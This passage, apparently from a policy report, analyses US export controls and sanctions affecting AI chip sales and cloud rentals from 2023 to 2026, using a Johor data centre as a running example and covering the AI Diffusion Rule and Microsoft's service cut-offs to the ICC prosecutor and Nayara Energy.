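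In the Johor example, the headquarters test did not require a licence for the sale because the buyer was the Singaporean-owned operator. Malaysia was also not among the countries to which every shipment of such chips needed a licence. Once the operator had installed the chips, it could rent them to the Chinese company without a licence. The table shows how the October 2023 rule treated this case and some close variations.

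| Transaction | Did BIS require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships the chips to the Chinese company in China | Yes |
| The Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys the chips for its own building in Johor | Yes, because of its parent |
| The Singaporean-owned operator buys the chips for Johor | No |
| The operator rents those chips to the Chinese company over the internet | No |
| The operator hands the chips over to the Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary | Yes, because of its parent |
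| An American provider rents chips in Virginia to the Chinese company | No, unless it knows that the service will assist certain weapons projects |

One can reasonably argue that the operator's purchase should have needed a licence if it bought the chips for this particular customer. The headquarters test depended on where the chips were "destined", and a related part of the 2023 rule listed the "end-user" among the parties whose headquarters mattered. The company that trains its models on the chips might seem to be that end user. But the EAR define an end user as someone who both receives and uses the item, and the Chinese company never receives the chips. BIS had also long held that an operator in this position sells a service.

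Another possibility was to treat each new rental as an in-country transfer. BIS took a broad view of such transfers in 2023, saying that sending a machine to a repair shop, or even to another company for storage, changes its end use and end user. It did not apply this to repairs by a visiting technician, provided that the authorised user keeps possession and control. BIS was discussing repairs, but the same test would favour the Johor operator, which keeps the chips in its own building and decides who may log in.

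The rule put no restrictions on IaaS providers, but BIS asked for comments on possible ones, as the law firm Covington noted in *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). BIS wanted to know how a provider could tell that a customer was developing a large AI model with dangerous capabilities, and what know-your-customer checks it could reasonably carry out. Providers had told BIS in 2008 that they could not see what their customers were doing, which made these questions difficult for them to answer.

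BIS also asked whether engineers could build the limit into the hardware. In its example, a group of up to 256 AI chips would work together normally but could exchange data with the outside at no more than one gigabyte per second. Each chip would hold a secret key to prove that it belonged to the group. Customers could still train small and medium-sized models, but would have trouble combining many groups to train a very large one. BIS suggested it might exempt such products from the chip controls. The customer's identity would then have mattered less, since the same limit would apply to a tenant in Shanghai and one in Kuala Lumpur.

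### What Americans could not support

BIS can also regulate what people do, even when the goods involved are outside the EAR. Its control on support for weapons programmes dates from the early 1990s and applies to "US persons". According to BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), these include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States.

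In October 2022 BIS extended the control to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. US persons needed a licence to deliver equipment or materials to these factories, authorise such deliveries or service the equipment, even if the items were not subject to the EAR. BIS exempted clerical work such as arranging shipments. It justified the control by saying that chips from these factories could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

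BIS did not use this rule as a model for controlling American cloud companies, although it would have been a natural one because it depends on who provides a service and does not require anything to cross a border. An American company needed a licence to service a machine in an advanced Chinese chip factory, but not to rent thousands of finished chips in Virginia to a Chinese company that was not under sanctions.

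The control would have had less effect on foreign operators. The company in Johor is not a US person, although an American engineer working there is. BIS told companies that the control did not bind a foreign employer just because it employed Americans, unless the employer knew that an employee was a US person and was breaking the rules. Commenters objected that firms abroad would respond by hiring fewer Americans, and that they could easily give the work to someone else. BIS answered that the control was narrow and was not intended to have this result. The objection would be stronger against a control on cloud work, since an operator could assign a Chinese customer's account to a Malaysian engineer.

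Commenters on the 2022 chip controls also argued that American restrictions would help Chinese competitors. BIS agreed that the rules might give Chinese suppliers an opportunity, but said it had chosen items that Chinese companies needed and that nobody in China was yet making. That answer is reasonable for the most advanced chips. It would be less convincing for a control that applied only to American cloud companies, because an operator in Malaysia could rent out the same Nvidia chips.

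### Proposals to check the customer

Researchers had started to study rental before the 2023 rule. In May 2023 CSET examined ways for the United States to limit Chinese access to advanced chips through the cloud. In a paper published in October by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer checks for companies that rent out enough computing power to train the most advanced models. In 2024 Heim and other researchers argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could help governments by keeping records, verifying what customers tell them and enforcing rules.

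On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that was not an export control. Its legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not depend on an export but requires a declared emergency, in this case one over foreign cyberattacks.

Two presidents had ordered parts of the proposal (National Law Review, 2024). In January 2021 President Trump told the department to make American IaaS providers identify their foreign customers, mainly because hackers were renting American servers for attacks. In October 2023 President Biden added a duty to report when foreigners used these services to train certain large AI models.

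Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes a proposal that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report on large AI training runs. The Secretary of Commerce could have exempted providers, but could also have prohibited or restricted service to customers from particular foreign jurisdictions. The power to restrict service went well beyond record-keeping, and BIS had not tried to use the EAR to stop American companies from renting machines to a class of foreign customers.

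The checks would also have reversed part of the 2009 opinion, in which BIS said that providers did not have to ask about nationality. To find out which customers were foreign, a provider would in practice have had to ask Americans for information too.

For AI training, Biden's order set a provisional threshold until the department wrote its own. It covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations to train, on a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The thousand H100s in Johor can perform about

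1,000 × 989.4 trillion ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

at 16-bit precision. That is about a hundredth of the required speed. Even if the chips ran perfectly without a break, they would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A rental of this size in Virginia would have brought the customer under the identity checks, but no one would have had to report the training run.

Neither duty would have applied in Johor. The operator is not an American provider, and it is not a reseller because it rents out its own machines. An American cloud company could also have served the customer from Johor through a local subsidiary without either duty applying. McClafferty and Mince (2024), in *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, report that the department had decided, in response to earlier comments, not to cover American providers' foreign subsidiaries.

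### The industry's objections

The department had first asked for comments in September 2021 and said that the 2024 proposal incorporated many of them. It took further comments until 29 April 2024. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, wrote that it had "grave concerns" about the proposal, which it said had several "fatal flaws". It argued that the rule would harm a wide range of internet companies, people around the world who value the privacy and security of their information, and ultimately American national security.

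The privacy objection has some merit. To verify identities, providers would have to collect and keep personal information that they might not otherwise hold, and hackers could steal it. A journalist or dissident who rents a server could face serious consequences if a government obtained the records. But providers already know a good deal about customers who pay by card, and a company that rents thousands of AI chips usually signs a contract in its own name. The privacy problem comes mostly from applying the checks to ordinary servers.

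Checking customers would also cost some providers more than others, relative to their revenue. A web-hosting company with many small foreign customers would have to check all of them, though each brings in little revenue. For a provider renting out a large AI cluster, the cost of checking one customer would be tiny compared with the rent. A rule aimed only at large AI clusters could have avoided most of this burden, but it would have done little about hackers, because they do not need an AI cluster to launch an attack.

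Providers also had reason to worry about losing customers, because the rule would have bound American companies but not most of their foreign rivals. A foreign customer who disliked the checks could have rented from one of those rivals instead. The exemption for foreign subsidiaries would have reduced this risk, since the customer could have stayed with the same American company and used its data centre abroad. But the exemption also made the rule easier to avoid. If the department had removed it, American companies would have been at a greater disadvantage in the countries where they compete most directly with local providers.

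The department had issued no final rule by the end of 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, the source of the duty to report training runs. The revocation did not affect Trump's 2021 order on identifying customers.

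## The worldwide chip rule of 2025 and the competitiveness case against it

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip controls to the whole world. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country but exempted many sales. BIS wanted the largest AI clusters to stay in the United States and countries it trusted. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

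The rule would have given BIS more influence over foreign data centres than it had ever had. In response, cloud companies argued at length that such controls drive customers to foreign competitors, especially Chinese ones.

### Three groups of countries

BIS put 18 close partners, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, in the first group. It chose countries whose governments had acted to stop the diversion of advanced technology, and where it expected companies to use AI in ways that served American and allied security. Companies from these countries could generally buy chips there without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions.

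China, the other D:5 countries and Macau stayed under the existing restrictions. All other countries were in a middle group, which included Malaysia, Singapore, India, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members.

Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. At 15,832 TPP for each H100, that makes

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips.

The research house MIDF arrived at the same figure, as TechNode Global reported. Newer, faster chips would have used up the allocation sooner. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its limit and then refuse them. The default limit was the same for India as for Malta, but BIS could double it for a country whose government promised to protect the chips.

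Unless its headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The Singaporean-owned operator in Johor could therefore have bought its thousand H100s directly from a supplier. BIS described no condition on the exemption for small orders that would have stopped the operator from renting them to a Chinese company. BIS considered such quantities far too small for training the most advanced models.

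### Approved operators

Large data centres would mostly have relied on another route, in which BIS approved an operator in advance as a "validated end user". An operator from a middle-group country could have applied for approval country by country. Its limit in each country would have risen from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.064 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) by 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep each operator's cluster about a year behind those needed to train the most advanced models.

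The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed that chips sent to approved operators did not count towards the national allocation. A country could have several such operators, and from the second quarter of 2025 a single one could have had more computing power than the entire allocation. The widely reported "cap" of 50,000 chips therefore applied only to buyers without approval, and a country's total could have been much higher.

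Companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country could apply for a single approval covering every country except Macau and those in the D:5 group. In return, they could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those other countries. An American company with a million H100s, for example, could have installed up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

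Approved operators also had to meet security requirements, including FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. A data centre in Malaysia would have had to meet this standard to receive the chips, even if it had no American customers.

### Controlling rentals through the supply of chips

BIS did not need to classify remote access as an export to do any of this. It attached conditions to the chips used for IaaS, and it stated that the rule put no new restrictions on people who used AI models through applications or programming interfaces.

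A buyer in a partner country had to certify that it would get BIS's permission before renting a company from outside the group enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. A German cloud provider would have needed American permission to let a Polish company train such a model on machines in Frankfurt. Under BIS's 2009 opinion, the rental was a service outside the EAR, but the provider could not have bought the chips under this exemption without making the promise. BIS was already using this method in 2009, when it restricted remote access to some exported computers.

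The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights). Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, although BIS exempted many transfers to companies from partner countries. BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, since anyone could download the better model.

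This control extended to models trained abroad. BIS treated the chips as a major part of the "plant" that produced the weights, so a model trained in Dubai on Nvidia chips could have been subject to the EAR even if its developer had no other connection with the United States. The claim ran from American technology to the factory's equipment, then to the chip and finally to the model. European governments had objected to a shorter chain in the 1982 pipeline dispute. BIS could argue that the weights were dangerous in themselves, an argument the United States had not made about pipeline compressors.

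BIS also told IaaS providers to treat it as a new warning sign if they helped to train a controlled model for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the partner countries. The provider was then expected to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise the provider might have aided a violation if the customer sent the weights abroad without a licence. Leaving the weights on an American server and using the model online would not have counted as an export.

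### What companies and governments objected to

Oracle attacked the rule before BIS published it. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, a response to a draft of the rule, Oracle executive Glueck (2025) wrote that BIS was regulating "nearly all commercial cloud computing globally" for the first time. Glueck also said that the rule would cut American companies' worldwide market for chips by 80 per cent, to China's benefit. The post's only support for this figure was a link to a newspaper article.

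Glueck's practical objections were better. Thousands of commercial data centres did not meet FedRAMP High and had no commercial reason to. The standard requires annual outside audits and specific staffing and access controls. Companies had chosen their sites over many years based on where they could get power and network connections. Glueck also argued that clusters large enough to train the most advanced models use too much electricity to hide, so BIS could identify those clusters and their customers and leave other data centres alone. That approach would not have dealt with companies that bought chips in one country and smuggled them to another.

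Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, from February 2025, focused on customers' confidence. Companies in the middle group worried they would not be able to buy enough AI computing power from American providers. Microsoft predicted they would turn to China, as many countries had done for 5G mobile networks, and called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025) quotes the company's president, Brad Smith, as writing that Beijing was already telling governments that "countries can't rely on the US".

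Microsoft wanted to abolish the numerical limits but keep the security standards. This position was coherent, since of the two, only the standards protect chips from theft. It also suited Microsoft, which could afford to meet the standards more easily than a small competitor could. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) summed up the effect on Microsoft and Oracle as "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" and listed "Malaysia's Stranded Capacity" among the consequences.

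Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret and that it would control technology found in "mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". The complaint about secrecy was largely fair, because BIS set the rule's terms before asking for public comments. Its objection about consumer hardware was weak, since BIS had extended an existing exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres to every country outside Macau and the D:5 group.

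Two trade associations, representing chip firms and makers of chip-making equipment, also wrote to President Biden to complain, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025). In Europe, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objected that the United States was treating EU members and NATO allies unequally.

European governments had a legal reason to care about unequal treatment, because goods are supposed to move freely within the EU's single market. A German company that bought chips under the exemption had to promise not to pass them on to a Polish company without American permission. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) describes a question in which members raised the threat to the single market. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU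 "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

Poland asked Washington why it was in the middle group. The deputy digital affairs minister, Dariusz Standerski, said Poland was using less than a tenth of its new limit and would have a problem only in the long term, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski said countries in this group were being told to forget about developing their own superintelligence. This was close to BIS's stated aim, which was to let them train any model short of the most advanced.

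Malaysia's deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, was calmer. In January, Liew did not expect the limits to affect existing data centres, according to MIDA's *Malaysia's data centres unaffected by US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). A month later, Liew said the limits would make new data centres harder to develop but still did not expect them to affect the industry as a whole, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US restrictions on AI chip exports to affect data centre development* (2025).

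### Could Chinese suppliers have replaced American ones?

According to Breaking Defense (2025), critics compared AI chips with drones, arguing that American limits on drone exports had helped Chinese manufacturers take over the world market. The comparison works only if China can make enough AI chips to export. Defenders of the rule replied that China could not, and that most countries would therefore accept American conditions.

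The available estimates support the defenders on supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from December 2025, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The 2025 figure was twice the highest public estimate. Even on those assumptions, Huawei's chips would have provided only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027 because Nvidia's output grows faster.

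Epoch AI, a research group, reached a similar figure of less than 4 per cent for 2026. It found that the main limit was high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to get data quickly enough. The figure included foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or could smuggle in. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output might have stayed at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* was more optimistic about China's ability to make the processors themselves. It predicted that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 that processor production would no longer be the bottleneck. This is compatible with Epoch's estimate, because a processor without enough memory is of little use for AI. But Epoch also expected the memory shortage to ease by 2030. The defenders' argument is therefore strong for the three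 years that the allocation covered and weaker for a data centre meant to run for twenty.

Chinese production equal to a small share of Nvidia's output could still matter politically. If Poland was using less than a tenth of its allocation, it needed the equivalent of fewer than 5,000 H100s. China could probably have supplied a few projects of that size if it had been willing to leave its own companies with fewer chips. China's total output does not show how many chips it exports, or whether foreign customers would accept Huawei's software. It is therefore a reason to doubt that China would take over most of the market, but not that it would win particular governments as customers.

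China is the clearest example of a large market that American chipmakers have lost. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company's share there had "dropped to zero". Huawei has benefited, which supports the companies' argument. But Beijing wants Chinese firms to buy domestic chips anyway, and other governments have no comparable chipmaker to protect.

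Cloud market share abroad would be a more direct test of whether customers left American providers. The Synergy estimates for Europe cover 2017 to 2022, before the rule, and measure the share held by European companies, not Chinese ones. Later figures could not settle the matter either, because BIS never enforced the limits and market totals combine AI with ordinary storage and business software. A Chinese cloud company could also gain foreign customers while running on Nvidia chips, in which case the United States would have lost cloud sales but not chip sales.

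Investment figures are similarly hard to interpret. By the second quarter of 2025, Malaysian authorities had approved 42 data-centre projects in Johor worth 164.45 billion ringgit, or about 39 billion dollars, according to DealStreetAsia's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*. Microsoft announced a 700-million-dollar expansion in Poland a month after BIS put the country in the middle group. Investors did not rush to leave, but they may have expected the new administration to drop the rule, and some of the Johor approvals predate it.

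The companies' best argument was that frequent rule changes made them less reliable suppliers. BIS had changed its chip controls in October 2022, in October 2023 and three times in 2024. A customer choosing a provider for the next ten years could reasonably worry about the next change, even if it had no good Chinese alternative yet. Dropping the rule after four months did not remove this worry, because the government could still bring in a new one.

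Defenders also valued the bargaining power that the rule gave the United States. Anthropic argued that the rule would let the United States set the standards for AI technology and keep powerful computing infrastructure from China. The offer to double a country's allocation shows how the bargaining might have worked, since the country's government would first have had to promise to protect the chips. But countries that dislike the terms have a reason to look for other suppliers, and the United States would lose some bargaining power if they found one.

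### The guidance of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely adopted the critics' case in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", and it promised a replacement. Despite the announcement's title, the rule stayed in the regulations for the time being. BIS said it planned to publish a formal rescission and told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime.

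On the same day, BIS warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* explains that BIS saw a high probability that the chips' makers had used American technology, software or machinery. A data centre that switched from Nvidia to Huawei might therefore still be subject to American export law. This makes Huawei less attractive to any company that also needs American suppliers, although it gives governments another reason to complain about American overreach.

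BIS also addressed rentals directly, in what it called an update to its earlier advisory opinions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) described three situations that might require a licence:

- A supplier sends chips to an IaaS provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a company with its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
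- Someone transfers chips that an IaaS provider already has, knowing that the recipient will use them for such training.
- A US person supports such training, for example by performing a service.

In each case, BIS required a licence only if the person also knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If the Chinese company in Johor was training a model to recommend shoes, nobody needed a licence on this ground. If the operator's American engineer knew that the model was for designing missiles, the engineer probably needed one.

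The second situation could be read as treating a new rental customer as a new end user, which would have made many rentals in-country transfers. But BIS referred to use by a "transferee", which suggests that somebody else takes over the chips. BIS did not say in the statement that giving a customer remote access is a transfer. The statement covered only training, although the press release had also warned about inference (running a finished model).

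Being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so BIS told companies not to avoid learning the facts. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interpreted the guidance as preparation for cases against companies that had ignored warning signs. An IaaS operator can at least find out whether a customer works for an army.

BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese companies if those models could support weapons or military intelligence. Parties on the list need a licence to receive some or all items subject to the EAR, so a foreign operator could lose its supply of American chips for providing a service that US law did not forbid. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) points out that this could punish companies that lacked the knowledge required for a violation,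 or whose work had no other connection with the EAR.

As A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* notes, these documents were not official rules. They gave companies less certainty than the Diffusion Rule, which gave data-centre operators numbers to plan around. But they did not restrict most commercial rentals, so they burdened cloud companies far less.

### Conditions on sales to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again used chip sales to control remote users, this time through sales to buyers in China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 from the United States to China and Macau, which BIS had normally refused. A chip qualified for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its memory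 could transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The applicant, usually the seller, must describe how the buyer will screen its customers and keep out military users and other prohibited parties. The applicant must also list any intended IaaS customers that are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have a parent company there. BIS can therefore see the names of many remote users before it decides whether to approve the export.

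A buyer that rents out the chips also may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Nor may it give a prohibited party remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on them. If a Chinese cloud company uses H200s to train a chatbot, for example, it must keep the Chinese military from using the chatbot online. The Diffusion Rule had placed no new restrictions on this kind of access.

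The buyer's consent gives these conditions a firm legal basis, though they are hard to enforce. BIS says it will routinely check the seller's certifications by whatever methods it chooses, but it cannot inspect a data centre in China without China's consent. BIS can refuse later licences, but that matters to the buyer only as long as it wants more American chips.

BIS also tried to protect American customers. The seller must show that exports will not delay American orders. The total computing power of a chip model sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

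The new policy did not apply to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. BIS might approve H200s for a company in Shanghai, but it would normally refuse them to the same company's subsidiary in Johor. BIS did not explain this difference in the published rule. It is hard to justify on security grounds alone, since Malaysia could inspect a data centre in Johor at American request, and China is much less likely to allow or carry out such an inspection.

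### The headquarters test survives

When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it moved the headquarters test for the most advanced chips into the new worldwide licence requirement. The decision not to enforce the rule therefore also unintentionally left some companies unsure, after May 2025, whether BIS was still enforcing the test.

On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the test was still in force. Crowell & Moring (2026) explain that the policy of non-enforcement covered only sales to which the test did not apply, and advise companies that might have broken the rule to consider reporting themselves. A supplier that had misunderstood the announcement could therefore have spent a year making sales without the licence they needed.

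Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) report that BIS let genuine operators who otherwise complied with the EAR keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice. Analysts quoted in Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm* thought that most of Malaysia's data-centre industry was safe for now, but that parts of it would suffer if large Chinese cloud companies slowed their expansion. Those companies could still rent chips in Malaysia from operators without a Chinese parent.

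## Service cut-offs and Europe's answers, 2025 to 2026

Chinese companies could keep renting American chips in Malaysia because export law applies only when somebody exports or transfers something. Sanctions law has no such limit and can forbid a company to serve a particular customer at all, wherever the servers are. In 2025, two Microsoft customers lost access to its services because of sanctions. One was a prosecutor in The Hague, whose case alarmed European governments. The other was an Indian oil refiner under European sanctions.

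### Why sanctions law reaches services

Under IEEPA, the president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The government can then freeze a foreigner's property and prohibit transactions that involve it. Orders under the statute usually also bar Americans from providing "funds, goods, or services" to anyone on the sanctions list. An email account or a rented server is a service, so the ban applies whether or not the customer received any technology.

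Ignorance is also less of a defence under sanctions than under BIS's controls on cloud services, which mostly depended on what the provider knew about the customer's work. The Treasury can fine a company for serving a listed person by mistake, and a deliberate violation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. A cautious company will therefore stop the service first and look for a licence afterwards.

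The statute exempts most published information, as well as personal communications that transfer nothing of value. Those exceptions might cover a private message to a sanctioned person, but they don't obviously cover a paid business account. The US Constitution also limits sanctions. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing its sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor against two American human rights advocates. The judge found that the ban probably restricted the advocates' speech too much, but that reasoning is of little help to a company that sells email.

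### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and a former defence minister. President Trump responded on 6 February 2025 with an order under IEEPA that named the Court's British prosecutor, Karim Khan.

Three months later, the Associated Press (2025) reported in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* that, according to Court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. His bank accounts in Britain were also blocked. US sanctions do not directly bind British banks, but few banks will risk losing access to dollars to keep one customer.

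Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the Court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection" of Khan, and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the Court. It did not say in that reply who had disconnected him. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the decision was the Court's, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). He compared the Court to Parliament, whose own technical staff can switch a member's email on or off. His account contradicts what Court staff told the Associated Press, although he accepted that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions.

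The sanctions would have had much the same effect whether Microsoft or the Court closed Khan's account. Microsoft could not lawfully serve Khan without a licence, so the Court could not keep both his account and an American supplier. The order listed Khan but not the Court, so Microsoft could keep serving everyone else there.

That distinction lasted until October 2026. By then the United States had sanctioned 13 Court officials, according to YAC News' *US prepares to sanction the ICC* (2026). On 9 October it sanctioned the Court itself, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Washington would ban transactions with the Court, as AFP's *US announces sanctions on ICC, hours after Nobel award to former judge* (2026) reports. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes a six-month ultimatum to the Court and its supporters. If the ban takes full effect, Microsoft will need a licence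 to serve anyone at the Court.

The Court had already started to look for alternatives, and in late 2025 it chose openDesk, a German package of open-source office software, to replace Microsoft's. The Court's digital evidence is harder to move than its email because the prosecutor's office built its system for collecting that evidence on Microsoft's cloud. Within three weeks of the first order, *Artificial Sanctions*, by the legal scholar Benjamin Thorne (2025), had examined the risk to the Court's digital evidence and use of AI.

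### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in western India and has about 8 per cent of the country's refining capacity and 7 per cent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the EU put Nayara on its sanctions list, and within days Microsoft suspended its services to the company.

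Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of EU sanctions and was keeping Nayara from its own data. According to Dhanam's *Delhi HC notice to Microsoft over suspension of services*, Nayara also argued that EU sanctions had no force in the United States, where Microsoft has its headquarters, or in India, where Nayara used the services. India's foreign ministry had said on the day of the listing that India does not recognise unilateral sanctions.

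Microsoft gave no public explanation, but it faced legal risk in Europe. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU, EU citizens anywhere, and any company "in respect of any business done in whole or in part within the Union". Microsoft has Irish and other European subsidiaries, and it may have relied on their staff or servers to support Nayara. A 2024 directive requires the maximum fine for a serious violation to be at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or 40 million euros.

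Nayara's complaint about interpretation still had some merit. The EU forbids companies from making "economic resources" available to a company on its sanctions list, and the term includes intangible assets that could be exchanged for money or goods. A software licence might qualify, but it is less clear that an email service the customer cannot resell would.

The court asked Microsoft to respond on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but Rediff (2025) reports that the court only recorded that the immediate problem was solved and allowed Nayara to return if it recurred. No judge decided whether EU law required the suspension or whether Indian law allowed it.

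The quick restoration suggests that a host country's courts can put pressure on a provider that does a lot of business there. The sanctions still hurt Nayara in other ways. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that the refinery had to cut production because it was short of storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

Indians therefore had the same complaint against the EU that Europeans had against the United States. In both cases, a government they did not elect had disrupted an important local business through a foreign supplier.

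### Europe's argument from dependence

European governments had worried about American access to their data since before the CLOUD Act. The Khan case added the fear of a "kill switch" with which Washington could turn off services a European institution relied on. *Criminal Court*, from heise online, quotes critics who said Europe urgently needed alternatives.

The case for dependence rests partly on market share. By Synergy Research Group's estimate, European providers' share of their home cloud market was still about 15 per cent in 2025, the same as in 2022, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 70 per cent. European providers had not shrunk. The market grew about sixfold between 2017 and 2024 as their share fell from 29 to 15 per cent, so their sales roughly tripled:

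6 × 15 ÷ 29 ≈ 3.1.

The harm from a cut-off depends on what customers use the service for, which market share does not measure. A city that stores old photographs with Amazon can wait a month for a replacement, but a hospital that keeps its patient records there cannot go that long without them.

Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, gave the best-known testimony under oath to a French Senate inquiry on 10 June 2025. A senator asked whether Carniaux could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said no, but added that this had never happened. Carniaux also said that Microsoft would resist unfounded requests and try to send investigators to the customer instead.

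Any honest lawyer for a company under US jurisdiction would have had to give this answer, because the CLOUD Act covers data in France. European politicians have often cited it as proof that American clouds are unsafe, but it concerned only access to data. Khan's case is better evidence about the loss of a service.

Milward told the British committee that cut-offs were against Microsoft's interests: "If we started willingly cutting off our customers, we would not have a business." Commercial interest makes it unlikely that Microsoft would willingly cut off a European ministry, but it does not protect the ministry if US law requires a cut-off. Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, made this point when he said that the US government had much more power over Microsoft than anyone else did.

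The strongest reply to the fear of a kill switch is that both customers cut off in 2025 were under sanctions and no European government had lost its cloud services. That reply weakened in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to withdraw its best models from customers not under sanctions.

### When an American order binds a European subsidiary

An overseas branch is legally part of its parent, so an order to an American company binds its branches everywhere. A subsidiary is a separate company under the law of the country where it was incorporated, but American law still reaches it in several ways.

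Under the CLOUD Act, a US court can order an American company to hand over data it controls, including a file held by its Irish subsidiary.

Most sanctions bind "US persons", a term that excludes companies incorporated abroad even if Americans own them. The main exceptions are the sanctions on Iran and Cuba, which also cover foreign companies that Americans own or control. But IEEPA also penalises anyone, American or foreign, who causes a US person to break sanctions.

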